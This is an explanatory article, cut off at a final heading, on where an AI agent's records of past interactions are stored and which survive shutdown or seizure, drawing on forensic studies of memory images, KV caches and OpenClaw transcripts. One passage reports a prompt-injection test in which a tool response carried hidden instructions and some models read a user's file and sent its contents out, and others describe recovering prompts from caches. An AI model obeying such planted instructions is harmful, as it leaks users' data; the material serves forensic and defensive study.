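# Where a language-model agent's record of past interactions is kept, and what survives shutdown or seizure

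## How a language-model agent carries information from one step to the next

A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and act over many steps. People use such agents to answer mail, manage calendars and talk to others on messaging services, and some run day and night. The model itself keeps nothing between one step and the next. If an agent has dealt with several hundred people and someone then switches it off or takes away its machine, the record of those dealings is mostly in files and databases that the surrounding software maintains, and partly on machines that the agent's owner may never have seen.

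In espionage, an agent file is an intelligence service's record of a person who works for it, covering identity, cover name, tasks, contacts and payments. An investigator can learn from it whom that person dealt with, for what purpose and how. The question is whether an investigator could learn as much from any of a software agent's data stores.

### One call to the model

At the start of each step, the software around the model, called the scaffold, combines the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any new input into one text. It sends this text to the model as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). The model generates a continuation, which may be an answer or a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to do something such as send a message or run a command. If it is a tool call, the scaffold carries out the request, adds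 the result to the text and calls the model again.

The model itself does not change from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. The opening message of a fifty-turn conversation therefore reaches the model fifty times. The guide adds that earlier replies in the history need not have come from Claude, since a developer may write them. The model has no separate memory of the conversation to check these replies against, so it relies on the history the software supplies.

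Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the loop into two lines, given here without the subscript for the weights:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x and has a goal g. The function R retrieves information relevant to the input from the memory M, and the model π uses the input, the goal and the retrieved information to choose an action a. The function U then updates M using the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. M changes from step to step, but the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, have no time index in Du's notation and stay the same. Du also stresses that U does more than append entries. It may summarise, merge and delete them, so M is not necessarily a faithful history.

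*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary case, in which each call is independent of the last and the parameters stay frozen after training. There are exceptions to both. Anthropic offers message threads, still in beta, in which the company's servers keep the conversation and the scaffold sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request and is deleted within an hour of its last use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists designs, such as Titans, that adjust some of their parameters while in use.

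### Where the information can lie

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people reach through Telegram, WhatsApp and similar services, is a convenient example because its documentation is unusually explicit about storage and it has already been analyzed forensically. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines a version from February 2026. OpenClaw's developers have since changed some of the file formats.

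The **context window** is the text a model can take into account in a single call. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists its contents as the instructions, every message, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions and the reply in progress. Most of the company's current models have room for a million tokens. The scaffold assembles the context anew for each call. The program running the model computes a set of numbers for each token and keeps them so that it doesn't have to process the token again. These numbers form the key-value (KV) cache, which Zhoubian and colleagues class as a transient state of the computation rather than a store in its own right. The cache is normally in the working memory of the machine running the model, so retrieving it would require capturing that memory.

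The OpenClaw version that Gruber and Hilgert examined did not save the assembled context to disk. Newer versions can save part of it. OpenClaw's *Database layout* describes an optional field on a user's message that stores the text the scaffold first sent to the model for that turn, including anything other components inserted around the user's words.

**Transcripts and tool-call logs.** The session transcript is the scaffold's record of messages, tool calls and results in order. The scaffold writes it as events happen, and the model doesn't control what goes in. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes an append-only transcript in which each entry points to its parent, and from which the scaffold rebuilds the context for later turns. This helps investigators, because the agent can't carry on a conversation without the record. Each tool call has an identifier that its result repeats,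 so a reader can match the two. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, every session had its own text file. OpenClaw now keeps transcripts in an SQLite database, one per agent, and Nous Research's *Session Storage* reports the same change for another product, Hermes Agent.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the built-in process starts at 750,000 tokens for a million-token window. A model summarises the older turns, the scaffold saves the summary in the transcript, and recent messages stay word for word. The summarising model may not receive all the older turns, because OpenClaw caps its input at 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. If the history is longer, OpenClaw passes on a selection, with half the space given to the newest messages.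 The full history stays on disk, so after compaction the transcript still holds messages that the agent can't use unless it retrieves them.

Du calls the gradual loss "summarization drift". In Du's hypothetical example, an agent handles fifty interactions a day, and a rare but critical instruction from day one tends to be gone by the third round of summarising. Some providers, the companies that run models on their own servers, also do the compacting there. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes on the server, while OpenAI's equivalent can return an encrypted checkpoint, which OpenClaw stores for the next request. An examiner who finds such a checkpoint would have to rely on the original messages instead.

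**Memory files.** A memory file is a note for use in later sessions. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* lists a file of user preferences and relationships, a long-term file of lasting facts and decisions, and dated daily notes, all in plain text. The agent writes many of these notes itself through tool calls, for example because a user said "remember this" or because its instructions encourage it to record lasting facts. Just before compaction, the scaffold runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. A scheduled background job, which OpenClaw calls "dreaming", promotes selected items from the daily notes to the long-term file, favouring those that come up often and in varied searches. In September 2025, Anthropic described a similar tool for Claude, which lets the model create, update and delete files in a directory on the developer's own infrastructure.

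Memory files are weaker evidence than transcripts in one respect, because new text can overwrite old. OpenClaw's guidance for the preferences file is to replace an outdated entry in place, which removes the earlier one from that file. According to the same page, the model remembers only what is saved to disk and "there is no hidden state". That seems right for OpenClaw's own memory, but it does not cover what a provider may have kept.

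**Retrieval database.** The agent's notes outgrow its context, so a retrieval database lets it fetch the relevant ones. According to OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine*, the scaffold splits the memory files into 400-token passages, each overlapping its neighbour by 80 tokens. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the database stores both. A later query gets its own embedding, and the search returns the passages with the closest embeddings, combined with keyword matches. The agent doesn't control this process. The scaffold starts indexing about a second and a half after a memory file changes. If the owner turns on transcript indexing, the scaffold also adds conversations, normally once the agent has been quiet for thirty seconds. Because the database stores the passages as readable text, it amounts to a second copy of the notes.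 OpenClaw uses OpenAI's embeddings by default, so it also sends the passages to OpenAI.

A model's weights change only through training. The company that made the model trains it first, and someone may later fine-tune it, which changes the weights or a small add-on called an adapter. Information from a conversation enters the weights only if a person or company collects transcripts, turns them into training data and trains the model on them.

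### One handle, followed through

Suppose a contact with the handle @north_quay asks an OpenClaw agent on Telegram to arrange a delivery. The version that Gruber and Hilgert examined stored the message in the transcript with a header containing the sender's display name, handle and numeric Telegram ID, and the time. Current versions record the text for the model before sending it, so a handle in that text is on disk even if the call to the model then fails.

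The handle is now also in the context, where it takes up a few tokens, each with entries in the KV cache. Because the scaffold resends the history, each later call includes the handle until compaction removes it. When the agent replies, the session's metadata may record the recipient's Telegram ID, which an examiner could use to tie the reply to the person even where the handle does not appear.

Once the conversation grows long enough, compaction removes the original message from the context. In the default mode for new installations, OpenClaw checks the summary for exact identifiers, but if the required facts do not fit, it drops the longest identifiers first. The agent may then continue arranging the delivery without the handle in its context, although the transcript still contains it.

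A memory file contains the handle only if the agent writes it there. A note that the contact at the harbour wants deliveries before nine would be useful to the agent without identifying anyone. If the note does include the handle, the indexer copies it into the retrieval database, twice if it falls where two passages overlap. If transcript indexing is on, the original message can end up there too. The weights are the only place the handle does not reach during normal operation. It gets into them only if someone later trains a model on the transcript.

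### What "shutdown or seizure" can mean

The phrase covers several events, and they affect different places.

If someone stops the program or it crashes, the operating system takes back its working memory but leaves the files on disk alone. When the program starts again, it can rebuild its context from the transcript.

If the machine loses power, every program on it loses its working memory, including the KV cache of any model running locally. The disk keeps its contents, though the last few writes may be lost.

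Investigators who take a disk can read the records on it unless the disk is encrypted. If it is, they need the key, so it can matter a good deal whether the machine was running and unlocked when they arrived.

Someone may have deleted records before a shutdown or seizure, but deleting a record in one place doesn't necessarily delete it elsewhere. For example, a memory note can be deleted while the conversation that prompted it remains in the transcript. The data in a deleted file also often remains for some time after deletion.

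If the provider closes the account, the agent can no longer use that provider's model, but nothing on the agent's own disk changes. A model can read a history that another model produced, so the owner could in principle point the scaffold at another company's model and continue. What the first provider still holds depends on its retention rules and on the law.

These events can happen together. In a single search, investigators might cut the power and remove an encrypted disk, leading the provider to close the account the same afternoon.

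### Carrier, duration, function or location

Researchers who survey agent memory classify it in other ways. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) classify it by carrier (text-like units, model parameters or internal "latent" states) and by function. The functions they distinguish are storing facts about users and the world, keeping experience that improves later problem-solving, and holding working notes on the current task. Zhoubian and colleagues classify memory partly by how long it lasts, and they exclude agent-level stores from their survey. Du uses the categories of working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory from psychology.

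Such schemes suit people who build agents, but they are less useful to an investigator because they group together kinds of memory that a seizure affects differently. In the formal model of Hu and colleagues, short-term and long-term memory share one container and differ only in how the agent uses it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what an investigator needs, with a table of where each kind of memory resides. However, its "parametric" family includes both KV caches and weights, even though a power cut erases a cache in working memory and leaves a model's saved weights intact.

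Search warrants and disclosure orders apply to premises, devices and companies, so it is more useful to divide these records by physical location. With a hosted model, the KV cache and the weights are on the provider's servers. Transcripts, memory files and the retrieval index are on the machine that runs the scaffold. By default, OpenClaw stores the transcripts and index in the same database file, so anyone who obtains that file may get both. The scaffold may run on a different machine from the one on the owner's desk. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* warns that in remote mode the database is on the remote host, and that checking a local Mac will not show what the agent is using.

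## Captures of a running machine's memory: what is left of the context window

The context window exists mostly in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. To generate a token, a standard language model uses the KV cache, which holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. For speed, the cache has to be close to the processor, either in the memory of a graphics card (GPU) or in the computer's main memory (RAM). RAM also holds the conversation as ordinary text while software prepares it for the model, and as the sequence of token numbers that the model reads.

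Forensic examiners call a copy of a running machine's memory a memory image. Experiments published in 2026 found that a good deal of data stays in memory after the software has finished using it, but the amount depends heavily on what the machine does next.

### The size of the cache

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several KV heads, which compute keys and values separately. In a standard design, the number of values in the cache is

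2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens

The 2 stands for key and value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model small enough for a phone, has 16 layers and 8 KV heads with a dimension of 64. One token therefore takes 2 × 16 × 8 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and 256 tokens take 4,194,304. At two bytes per number, that is about 8.4 megabytes, while the same passage stored as text would take roughly one kilobyte. An examiner who knows the model can calculate the same way how large a block of memory to look for.

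### Deleted chats in ten phone apps

*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, a paper by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a suspect who plans a crime using a chat app that runs its model on the phone, then deletes the conversation in the app. Police seize the phone while the app's process is still running. The researchers first tested this scenario with the app IRIS, which kept no chat log on disk. Over five turns, the cache grew from 7.71 to 19.48 megabytes. When they deleted the chat, the app dropped its reference to the cache but left the cached data in memory.

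Their tool, ORISA, takes an image of the app's memory and a copy of its files. It first finds the model file on disk and checks it against details in memory, such as the number of layers, because token numbers and caches can only be interpreted with the exact model that produced them. It then looks for the token list, a run of integers that all fall within the model's vocabulary and have valid positions attached, and converts it back to text. Next it locates the cache by its size and header and matches each entry to a token. It keeps working backwards past the start of the context window until the entries stop being valid. Finally, it rearranges the recovered data to fit a larger window and loads it into a fresh copy of llama.cpp, the open-source program that all ten apps in the main test use.

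That test covered 60 configurations: ten Android apps, each running three small models (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) with context windows of 256 and 512 tokens. In each configuration, the researchers fed the model invented project notes, including a codename, a PIN and a contact's name and email address, until the conversation exceeded 1,024 tokens. By then, most of the conversation had dropped out of the window. They then deleted the chat and copied the process's memory on a Google Pixel 6 that was rooted, which gave them full administrator rights.

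ORISA recovered all the tokens and cache entries inside the window. For Llama 3.2 at 256 tokens, the cache came to 4.194 million numbers, which matches the formula for the 1B version. ORISA also recovered an average of 38.02% of the tokens and 32.60% of the cache from the part of the conversation that had already left the window. These figures come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives 32.60% and 38.59%, but in the table 38.59% is the cache average for a single app, PocketPal.

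Recovery varied widely around these averages. ORISA found between 16% and 24% of the earlier tokens with a 256-token window, and between 37% and 74% with a 512-token window. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher recovery from the cache to the bigger buffer that an app sets aside for a larger window. Counting both parts, ORISA recovered 617 of the 1,056 tokens in an average conversation, or 58%.

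ORISA works backwards from the context window, so the extra text it recovers comes from just before the window, and the text it misses is mostly from the beginning of the conversation. A name that a contact gave only in the first message may therefore be lost. Standing instructions can be an exception. In an app called ChatterUI, the recovered tokens included a character description from the start of the session, which the app had marked as permanent.

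### Questioning the restarted session

Once ORISA has loaded the recovered cache, an examiner can continue the conversation by typing questions to the model. When asked to list the project notes in restarted sessions, the model gave an average of 46 correct facts out of the 94 the researchers had supplied. The original window had still contained 27 of them.

They also tested whether a restarted session behaves like the original, this time with a window large enough for the whole conversation. They asked 450 questions across 30 sessions, 300 about facts they had supplied and 150 about facts they had not. The original and restarted sessions each produced 26 false answers and 9 missed ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that investigators can treat a restarted session's answers as credible evidence of what the model would have said had the original continued.

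That claim is narrow because it concerns the model, not the user. All 26 false answers were to questions about facts that nobody had supplied, so the model invented something about one time in six. Asked for a client passphrase it had never seen, one session answered "DEBUG-ON-2025". The restart reproduces such inventions faithfully. The decoded token list avoids this problem because it contains the text the model read and wrote. A restarted session seems most useful for finding passages that the examiner then checks against the list. Xu and colleagues warn that continued questioning can shape the answers and advise returning to the recovered state when necessary.

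### Copies of the text itself

A memory image can also contain plain-text copies of prompts, which are easier to read than the cache. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random identifier into each prompt they sent to a llama.cpp server, then searched the server's memory for it. Each prompt left 13 or 14 copies in plain text. The server made them as it parsed the request, filled in the chat template and moved growing pieces of text to larger buffers. It released the buffers afterwards without clearing them.

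After twelve users sent prompts to the same server one after another, a single memory image contained 110 copies of text from eleven of them. The researchers also built a version of the server that cleared some of these buffers, but it still left 78 copies, from eleven of the twelve users.

Moving part of the computation to a GPU made little difference, because the software that handles the text still runs on the main processor. In that test, nine identifiers were in RAM after one request, and the same nine remained after ten idle seconds. Reusing the memory appears to destroy the text, rather than a few seconds passing. If so, a machine left idle since the conversation is a better source than one on which an agent has kept working.

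### Tool calls in RAM

When a provider runs the model, it also holds the KV cache, but the memory of the machine running the scaffold may still contain the text the scaffold sent and received, including tool calls. *With or Without Logs*, a paper by Satter, Salmon and colleagues for the 2026 DFRWS digital forensics conference, presents MCPRecon, a tool for finding these calls. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for agents to discover and use external tools.

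An MCP message is structured text, and a request to use a tool contains the tool's name and arguments. MCPRecon selects the processes likely to contain such messages and searches their memory for the standard's fixed keywords. It extracts the text around each match, discards anything that isn't a valid message, and pairs requests with responses by their shared identifier.

Satter and colleagues tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, each with three tool servers, on a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of RAM. They gave each of the six combinations three prompts, one asking which tools were available and two asking the agent to use a tool, and copied the memory only after the third. When each combination ran separately, MCPRecon recovered the matching messages for all 18 prompts, six tool listings and twelve tool calls. When both agents ran with all the servers on one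 machine and the researchers made a single copy at the end, it recovered 12 of the 18, three listings and nine calls.

All 18 exchanges took place in the combined run, so six left nothing that MCPRecon could recognise. The agents kept requesting memory as they worked, and new data probably overwrote the old. A message that survives only in part may also fail the validity checks. Satter and colleagues therefore caution against treating a missing trace as evidence that nothing happened.

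Finding no trace of a tool call in memory can be weak evidence that the agent didn't make it. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that an agent did or didn't make a certain call. If memory images reveal three calls in four, as in the combined run, finding nothing lowers the probability that the agent made the call from 50% to 20%. Twelve calls are too few to establish that rate, though, and if the machine had been busy for days after the call, finding nothing might hardly change the probability. MCPRecon also searches only for MCP messages, so it would miss an action that an agent took by other means.

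Part of an exchange can also survive while the rest is lost. In a further test, the researchers modified a weather server so that one of its responses contained hidden instructions to the agent. Two of the four models followed the instructions, read a file in the user's workspace and sent its contents back in the "country" field of another weather request. MCPRecon found that request, but neither the tool nor a manual search found the response with the instructions, which other data had probably overwritten. An investigator with only this image would know what the agent sent and which tool it used, but might conclude that the agent or its owner had decided to send it.

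The order of events can also be uncertain. MCP messages need not include a time, and their identifiers often count upwards, but the standard doesn't require this. An investigator can get a message's recipient and content from a recovered call, but has to get the date from another source, such as a transcript on disk.

### From cached numbers back to text

Sometimes an examiner may have the cache but neither the text nor the token list, for instance on a server that stores them separately. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, showed that the cache can be enough. Their most reliable method guesses one token at a time. It runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model and compares the resulting cache entries with the captured one:

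tᵢ = the token t that minimises D(Kᵢ, K(t | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here Kᵢ is the captured entry at position i, K(t | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the entry the local copy computes for candidate t after the tokens already recovered, and D is the distance between the two. To save time, the method tries the most likely tokens first and stops when one stands out clearly from the rest.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 real chat prompts and seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they had the same model and tuned the thresholds to it, they recovered nearly the exact text from the cache of any single layer they tried. When they had only the base version of a fine-tuned model, the similarity score (1 means identical text) fell to 0.89 for the first layer and 0.26 for a middle one. With a different model, the score stayed below 0.1, so the method failed. An investigator could therefore in principle read the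 cache of an openly published model, but would probably need the provider's help to read that of a proprietary one.

They also tried loading the whole cache into the model and asking it to repeat the previous content. This method is quicker, but it scored only 0.58 on average and, like ORISA's restarted sessions, relies on the model to report correctly.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for the usual type of language model, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, which is a theoretical reason to expect exact recovery to work. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from such states, so length need not be a barrier, at least up to that point.

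Luo and colleagues proposed protecting caches by scrambling each block of tokens with secret transformations and a fresh random shuffle. Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke this scheme in *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026). A block of 16 tokens can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways, but if all 16 tokens are the same, the shuffle changes only the position of one added marker. That leaves 16 distinguishable results, from which the researchers worked out the secrets that the system reuses for other blocks.

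The rest is a matter of looking things up. In the first layer of the models they tested, a token's value is

v(t) = W · N(E[t]) + β

where E[t] is the model's stored vector for token t, N is a normalisation, and W and β are fixed weights. Nothing in the expression depends on neighbouring tokens, so anyone with the weights can compute a complete dictionary in advance. Yi and colleagues recovered every token in 3,000 real prompts, using models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not the order of tokens within a block. A language model then guessed the order well enough to restore most of the meaning.

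Even without the order, this could show whether a known name or number appears, which investigators often want to know. In 100 made-up cases, each with 100 candidate passwords, card numbers or similar values, the method picked the right one 97.5% of the time. It requires running one's own prompts through the same system while the secrets are still in use. An investigator could probably do that only with control of the server or the operator's cooperation, and a cooperating operator could simply supply the secrets.

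### Caches on disk, swap and graphics memory

The context doesn't always stay in volatile memory. Agents repeatedly send long and largely unchanged contexts, and it is cheaper for an operator to keep the cache between calls than to recompute it. *Gandalf* (Irawan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses two one-day records of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much cache the same work would generate on two open models. The estimates range from 81 to 240 terabytes a day, with up to 8.6 terabytes in active use at once. That is more than a server's RAM can practically hold, so operators move some of it to solid-state drives (SSDs). *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes the usual route, from GPU memory to RAM, then through the file system to the drive.

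A cache on an SSD survives a power cut. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes on-disk storage of this kind in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and its successor model keeps the main part of the cache there for at least 72 hours. According to *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026), the common tiered systems store blocks from different sessions together in the order they leave RAM, which scatters each session across the drive. To find one agent's share, an examiner would need the index that connects blocks to sessions. Without it, the token-by-token method of Luo and colleagues would be hard to apply to deeper layers, because each guess depends on all the tokens before it.

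A locally run model can also leave a cache on disk. The llama.cpp server can optionally save a conversation's state to a file and restore it later. In 200 trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, a second user could always restore the first user's saved state, and in 126 trials the model then repeated a secret from the conversation. Gemma and Qwen models did so every time, while Phi-4 did so once in 50 attempts. A saved state may therefore contain a fact that the model doesn't repeat when it continues the conversation.

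Operating systems also write memory to disk. When RAM runs short, they can move part of a program's memory to an area of the disk called swap, and when a laptop hibernates, it saves its RAM to a file. Either could contain prompts, token lists or pieces of a cache. The experiments by Xu, Satter, Ibrahim and their colleagues used memory captures, so they don't show how often such data reaches the disk. On Android phones, swap is commonly a compressed area of RAM, so it is lost with the rest of RAM when the phone powers off.

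There is less evidence on what remains after the program ends. When Ibrahim and colleagues stopped their server, they found no identifiers in the memory regions they had been searching. They note that this doesn't show erasure, because ending a process removes the mappings they searched through, and the physical memory may keep its contents until something else uses it. Their counts also concern RAM, so they don't show what was still on the graphics card. A running server's software typically reserves a large part of GPU memory for caches and reuses it for new sessions, so on a busy machine remnants of any one session are unlikely to last long.

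### What power loss does

Cutting the power erases whatever part of the context existed only in memory. RAM chips can retain a fading trace for a few seconds, longer at very low temperatures, but a computer unplugged and taken to a laboratory will normally have nothing left in RAM to recover. The computer's disk may still hold swapped memory, a saved session or part of a cache, in addition to the agent's usual files.

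The loss may be modest for an agent that keeps a transcript, but it could be total in the case Xu and colleagues describe, where the suspect used an app without a log. All of ORISA's results depend on the app's process still running when the examiner copies its memory. Android may close an app in the background to free memory for others, so even a phone that stays on can lose the evidence between the arrest and the memory capture.

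### From phones to servers

ORISA's windows of 256 and 512 tokens are tiny by current standards. A context of a million tokens is about 3,900 times as long as the smaller one. ORISA found that a cache stays in memory until something overwrites it. This should also be true on servers, because it follows from how software ordinarily releases memory. The recovery rates would probably differ. ORISA found text from beyond the window because each app had set aside more memory than the window needed and nothing else had used that memory by the time of the capture.

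A shared server processes other agents' requests while one agent waits for a tool to finish. *EfficientAgent* (2026) describes how the contexts of those requests push older state out of the cache. A session might survive whole if the server has moved it to an SSD, or it might be lost within minutes, so an average of 38% is a poor guide to either case.

Newer models also depart from the size formula. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, because layers share cache entries and most of the numbers are stored in four bits. Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model, needs 32,768 bytes per token at two bytes per number. For a million tokens, DeepSeek's main cache would take about 0.9 gigabytes, while the formula gives 33 gigabytes for the Llama model.

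Such compression may make text harder to reconstruct. The dictionary method of Yi and colleagues uses values from the first layer, but in DeepSeek's model the first two layers look back only 128 tokens, and the server keeps their cache in RAM for minutes instead of writing it to the SSD. Only the cache from later layers reaches the SSD, in compressed form. Luo and colleagues could work from later layers, but the models they tested were much smaller and had conventional caches.

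## Examinations of disks: session transcripts and tool-call logs

Investigators can copy a disk and study the copy for months. On the machine that ran an agent's scaffold, the most informative files are usually the session transcripts, though not every product saves them. In one set of tests, a chat program saved the full text of a conversation to disk, but its underlying engine saved no conversation text when used directly.

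### Comparing disk images

An examiner who meets unfamiliar software has to find out which files it writes and what the entries in them mean. Differential forensic analysis settles this by experiment. The examiner makes a complete copy, or image, of a test machine's disk, performs one action, makes another image and compares the two:

δᵢ = the differences between qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁

Here qᵢ is the state of the disk before action σᵢ, qᵢ₊₁ is its state afterwards, and δᵢ is the trace the action left. Repeating this for many actions produces a catalogue of traces.

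Gruber and Hilgert used the method to study OpenClaw. They first read the program's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and performed a series of actions, including sending text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having the agent start subagents (temporary helpers that take on part of a task). After each action, a script listed the files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. A filter removed the changes that the operating system makes by itself. They then opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had entered.

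Other examiners can apply the resulting catalogue to a real machine without repeating the experiment. But it covers only what the researchers tried, so features they didn't use could leave traces it doesn't list.

### Reading a transcript

OpenClaw stored nearly all its data in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, and Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcripts were the richest source there. The following entry is invented and simplified but has the kind of fields they describe. It continues the example of @north_quay, the contact who asked the agent to arrange a delivery.

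```
{
  "id": "c81f",
  "parentId": "a207",
  "timestamp": "2026-02-11T21:14:09Z",
  "content": [
    { "type": "thinking",
      "thinking": "Delivery moved to Thursday. The driver needs the new time." },
    { "type": "toolCall",
      "id": "call_52",
      "name": "message",
      "arguments": { "channel": "telegram",
                     "to": "60417733",
                     "text": "Thursday 08:30, gate 4" } }
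  ]
}
```

An investigator would probably start with the tool call. At 21:14:09 UTC, by the machine's clock, the model issued a call for the scaffold to send a Telegram message to account 60417733, and the entry includes the message's exact wording. The investigator would then look for the result with the same identifier, call_52, where OpenClaw records the tool's output, a timestamp and an error flag. If the flag shows no error, the scaffold probably passed the message to Telegram, but the transcript cannot show that the driver read it.

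The parent identifier, a207, points to the preceding entry. Suppose that entry is @north_quay's message. Its header identifies the sender, and a separate line gives Telegram's own number for the message, which could help an investigator who asks Telegram for its records. The two entries connect a person who wanted a delivery moved with another who received the new time. Account 60417733 is only a number so far, but if its holder ever wrote to the agent, the header of that message will give a name. The entries already show the contacts, the task and the means of communication, which are much of what an intelligence service keeps in an agent file.

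The "thinking" text needs more caution. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, which for some models is the full text. For current Claude and Gemini models, according to Gruber and Hilgert, the providers return summaries, along with an encrypted version that an examiner can't read. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but they also cite research in which reasoning models often left out considerations that had affected their answers. The sentence about the driver is therefore a good lead to the purpose of the message, but weak proof of it.

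Other files help identify people who may have communicated with the agent. The configuration shows which messaging services the owner had connected, and for Telegram a separate file lists the accounts that were allowed to contact the agent. That file could identify someone whose messages are no longer on the disk. Photographs and voice notes that people sent are stored in their own folder. The transcript includes the path of each one, so an examiner can tell where in the conversation it was sent.

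A transcript can also contain much more than the owner saw. With some models, OpenClaw showed the user only the final answer, not the reasoning or tool calls. An owner might have received a one-line confirmation while the transcript records a dozen messages to people the owner had never heard of. Investigators who want to establish what the owner knew need to separate what the owner saw from what the transcript contains.

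### Scheduled jobs and subagents

Some of an agent's actions don't immediately follow a message. OpenClaw, for example, can run jobs on a schedule. The February version kept one file that defined the jobs and another for each job, with the time and outcome of every run. Jobs could run in the main conversation or in a separate session, so an examiner who read only the main transcript might miss those run separately.

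A subagent's transcript, read alone, seems to show a person giving orders. When an agent delegates a task, the scaffold opens a new session and records the agent's instructions there as if a user had written them. The parent agent's transcript shows where the instructions came from, because it contains the tool call that started the subagent, including the task and the new session's identifier.

OpenClaw also kept a registry of subagents with their tasks and their start and end times. Depending on the settings, it removed an entry as soon as the subagent finished or after a deadline, which was 60 minutes from creation by default. An empty registry is therefore poor evidence that the agent worked alone. The subagent's transcript often stayed on disk, even if the session index no longer listed it.

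Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action by its origin: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is inconclusive. The message to the driver is hard to classify. A contact asked for it, and the owner may have given only a general instruction, weeks earlier, to help people who write in.

### Deleted sessions and short-lived logs

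When someone deleted a session in the February version, OpenClaw kept the transcript, added the word "deleted" and the time to the file's name, and removed the session from the index. Programmers call this soft deletion. The renamed file gives an examiner both the transcript and the time of deletion.

The current version of OpenClaw stores transcripts in a database, but deleting a session still leaves a copy. According to the documentation, OpenClaw saves a compressed archive of the transcript in the same operation that removes the session's rows, and normally also writes it to a file with "deleted" in the name. OpenClaw sets no age limit on these archives by default.

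A session removed because of its age may not leave an archive, since OpenClaw describes the archive as part of explicit deletion. The default cutoff for stale session entries is 30 days, and unarchived sessions are capped at 5,000. An agent with several hundred contacts wouldn't reach the cap through them alone, but scheduled jobs and subagents can have sessions too.

The change of format also affects where to look. In OpenClaw's design for the new storage, a global database holds the scheduler's state and the list of tasks, while each agent's database holds its transcripts and tool outputs. An examiner who copies only the agent's database would miss the record of scheduled work. An upgraded machine can contain both formats. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* mentions archived copies of the older transcripts, which a user has to restore before going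 back to an earlier release. According to OpenClaw, some older installations also still have the former index file, which the program doesn't import at startup. Part of an agent's history could therefore be on the disk without appearing in the program.

OpenClaw's incognito sessions are the one clear exception. OpenClaw keeps their history in the running program's memory, so an investigator would need a memory capture to find it.

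Runtime logs, in which the scaffold records its own operation, were kept for a much shorter time in the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined. It wrote one log a day to the system's temporary folder. It deleted logs older than 24 hours, but only when the logging component started or its configuration changed. An agent that had run for a week without a restart might therefore still have a week of logs, and an investigator who started OpenClaw on the seized machine instead of on a copy might delete them. Operating systems may also empty the temporary folder at restart.

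Examiners can check the transcripts against the logs, which record the start and end of each tool call with the same identifier that the transcript uses. If a call is in the log but missing from the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. Examiners can't do this for older events once the logs are gone.

### Gaps in the OpenClaw record

The February version didn't save the assembled context, so an examiner can only approximate what the model was given. The transcript includes the text that the agent wrote to its files or read from them, and an examiner can often use this to rebuild an earlier version of a memory file. Changes that the owner made in an ordinary text editor don't appear in the transcript. OpenClaw also kept dated backups of its configuration, and the latest backup from before an incident is a reasonable guide to the settings in force at the time.

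The same request didn't always leave the same traces, even though the researchers had fixed every condition they could control. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of recurring tasks, so an investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. The configuration files, credentials and folder layout were the same from run to run, while the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. The catalogue is therefore a reliable guide to where OpenClaw keeps its records, but an examiner can't predict exactly which records a request will produce.

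The study covered one operating system and one version of the program. The researchers did not examine the companion phone apps or how well the evidence lasts over long periods. In *FALC*, a model of the traces AI systems leave from design to use, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) call such case studies valuable but too narrow to show the field as a whole. They add that investigators still have no established technique for analyzing many of the traces they find.

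### AutoGen: instructions without a history

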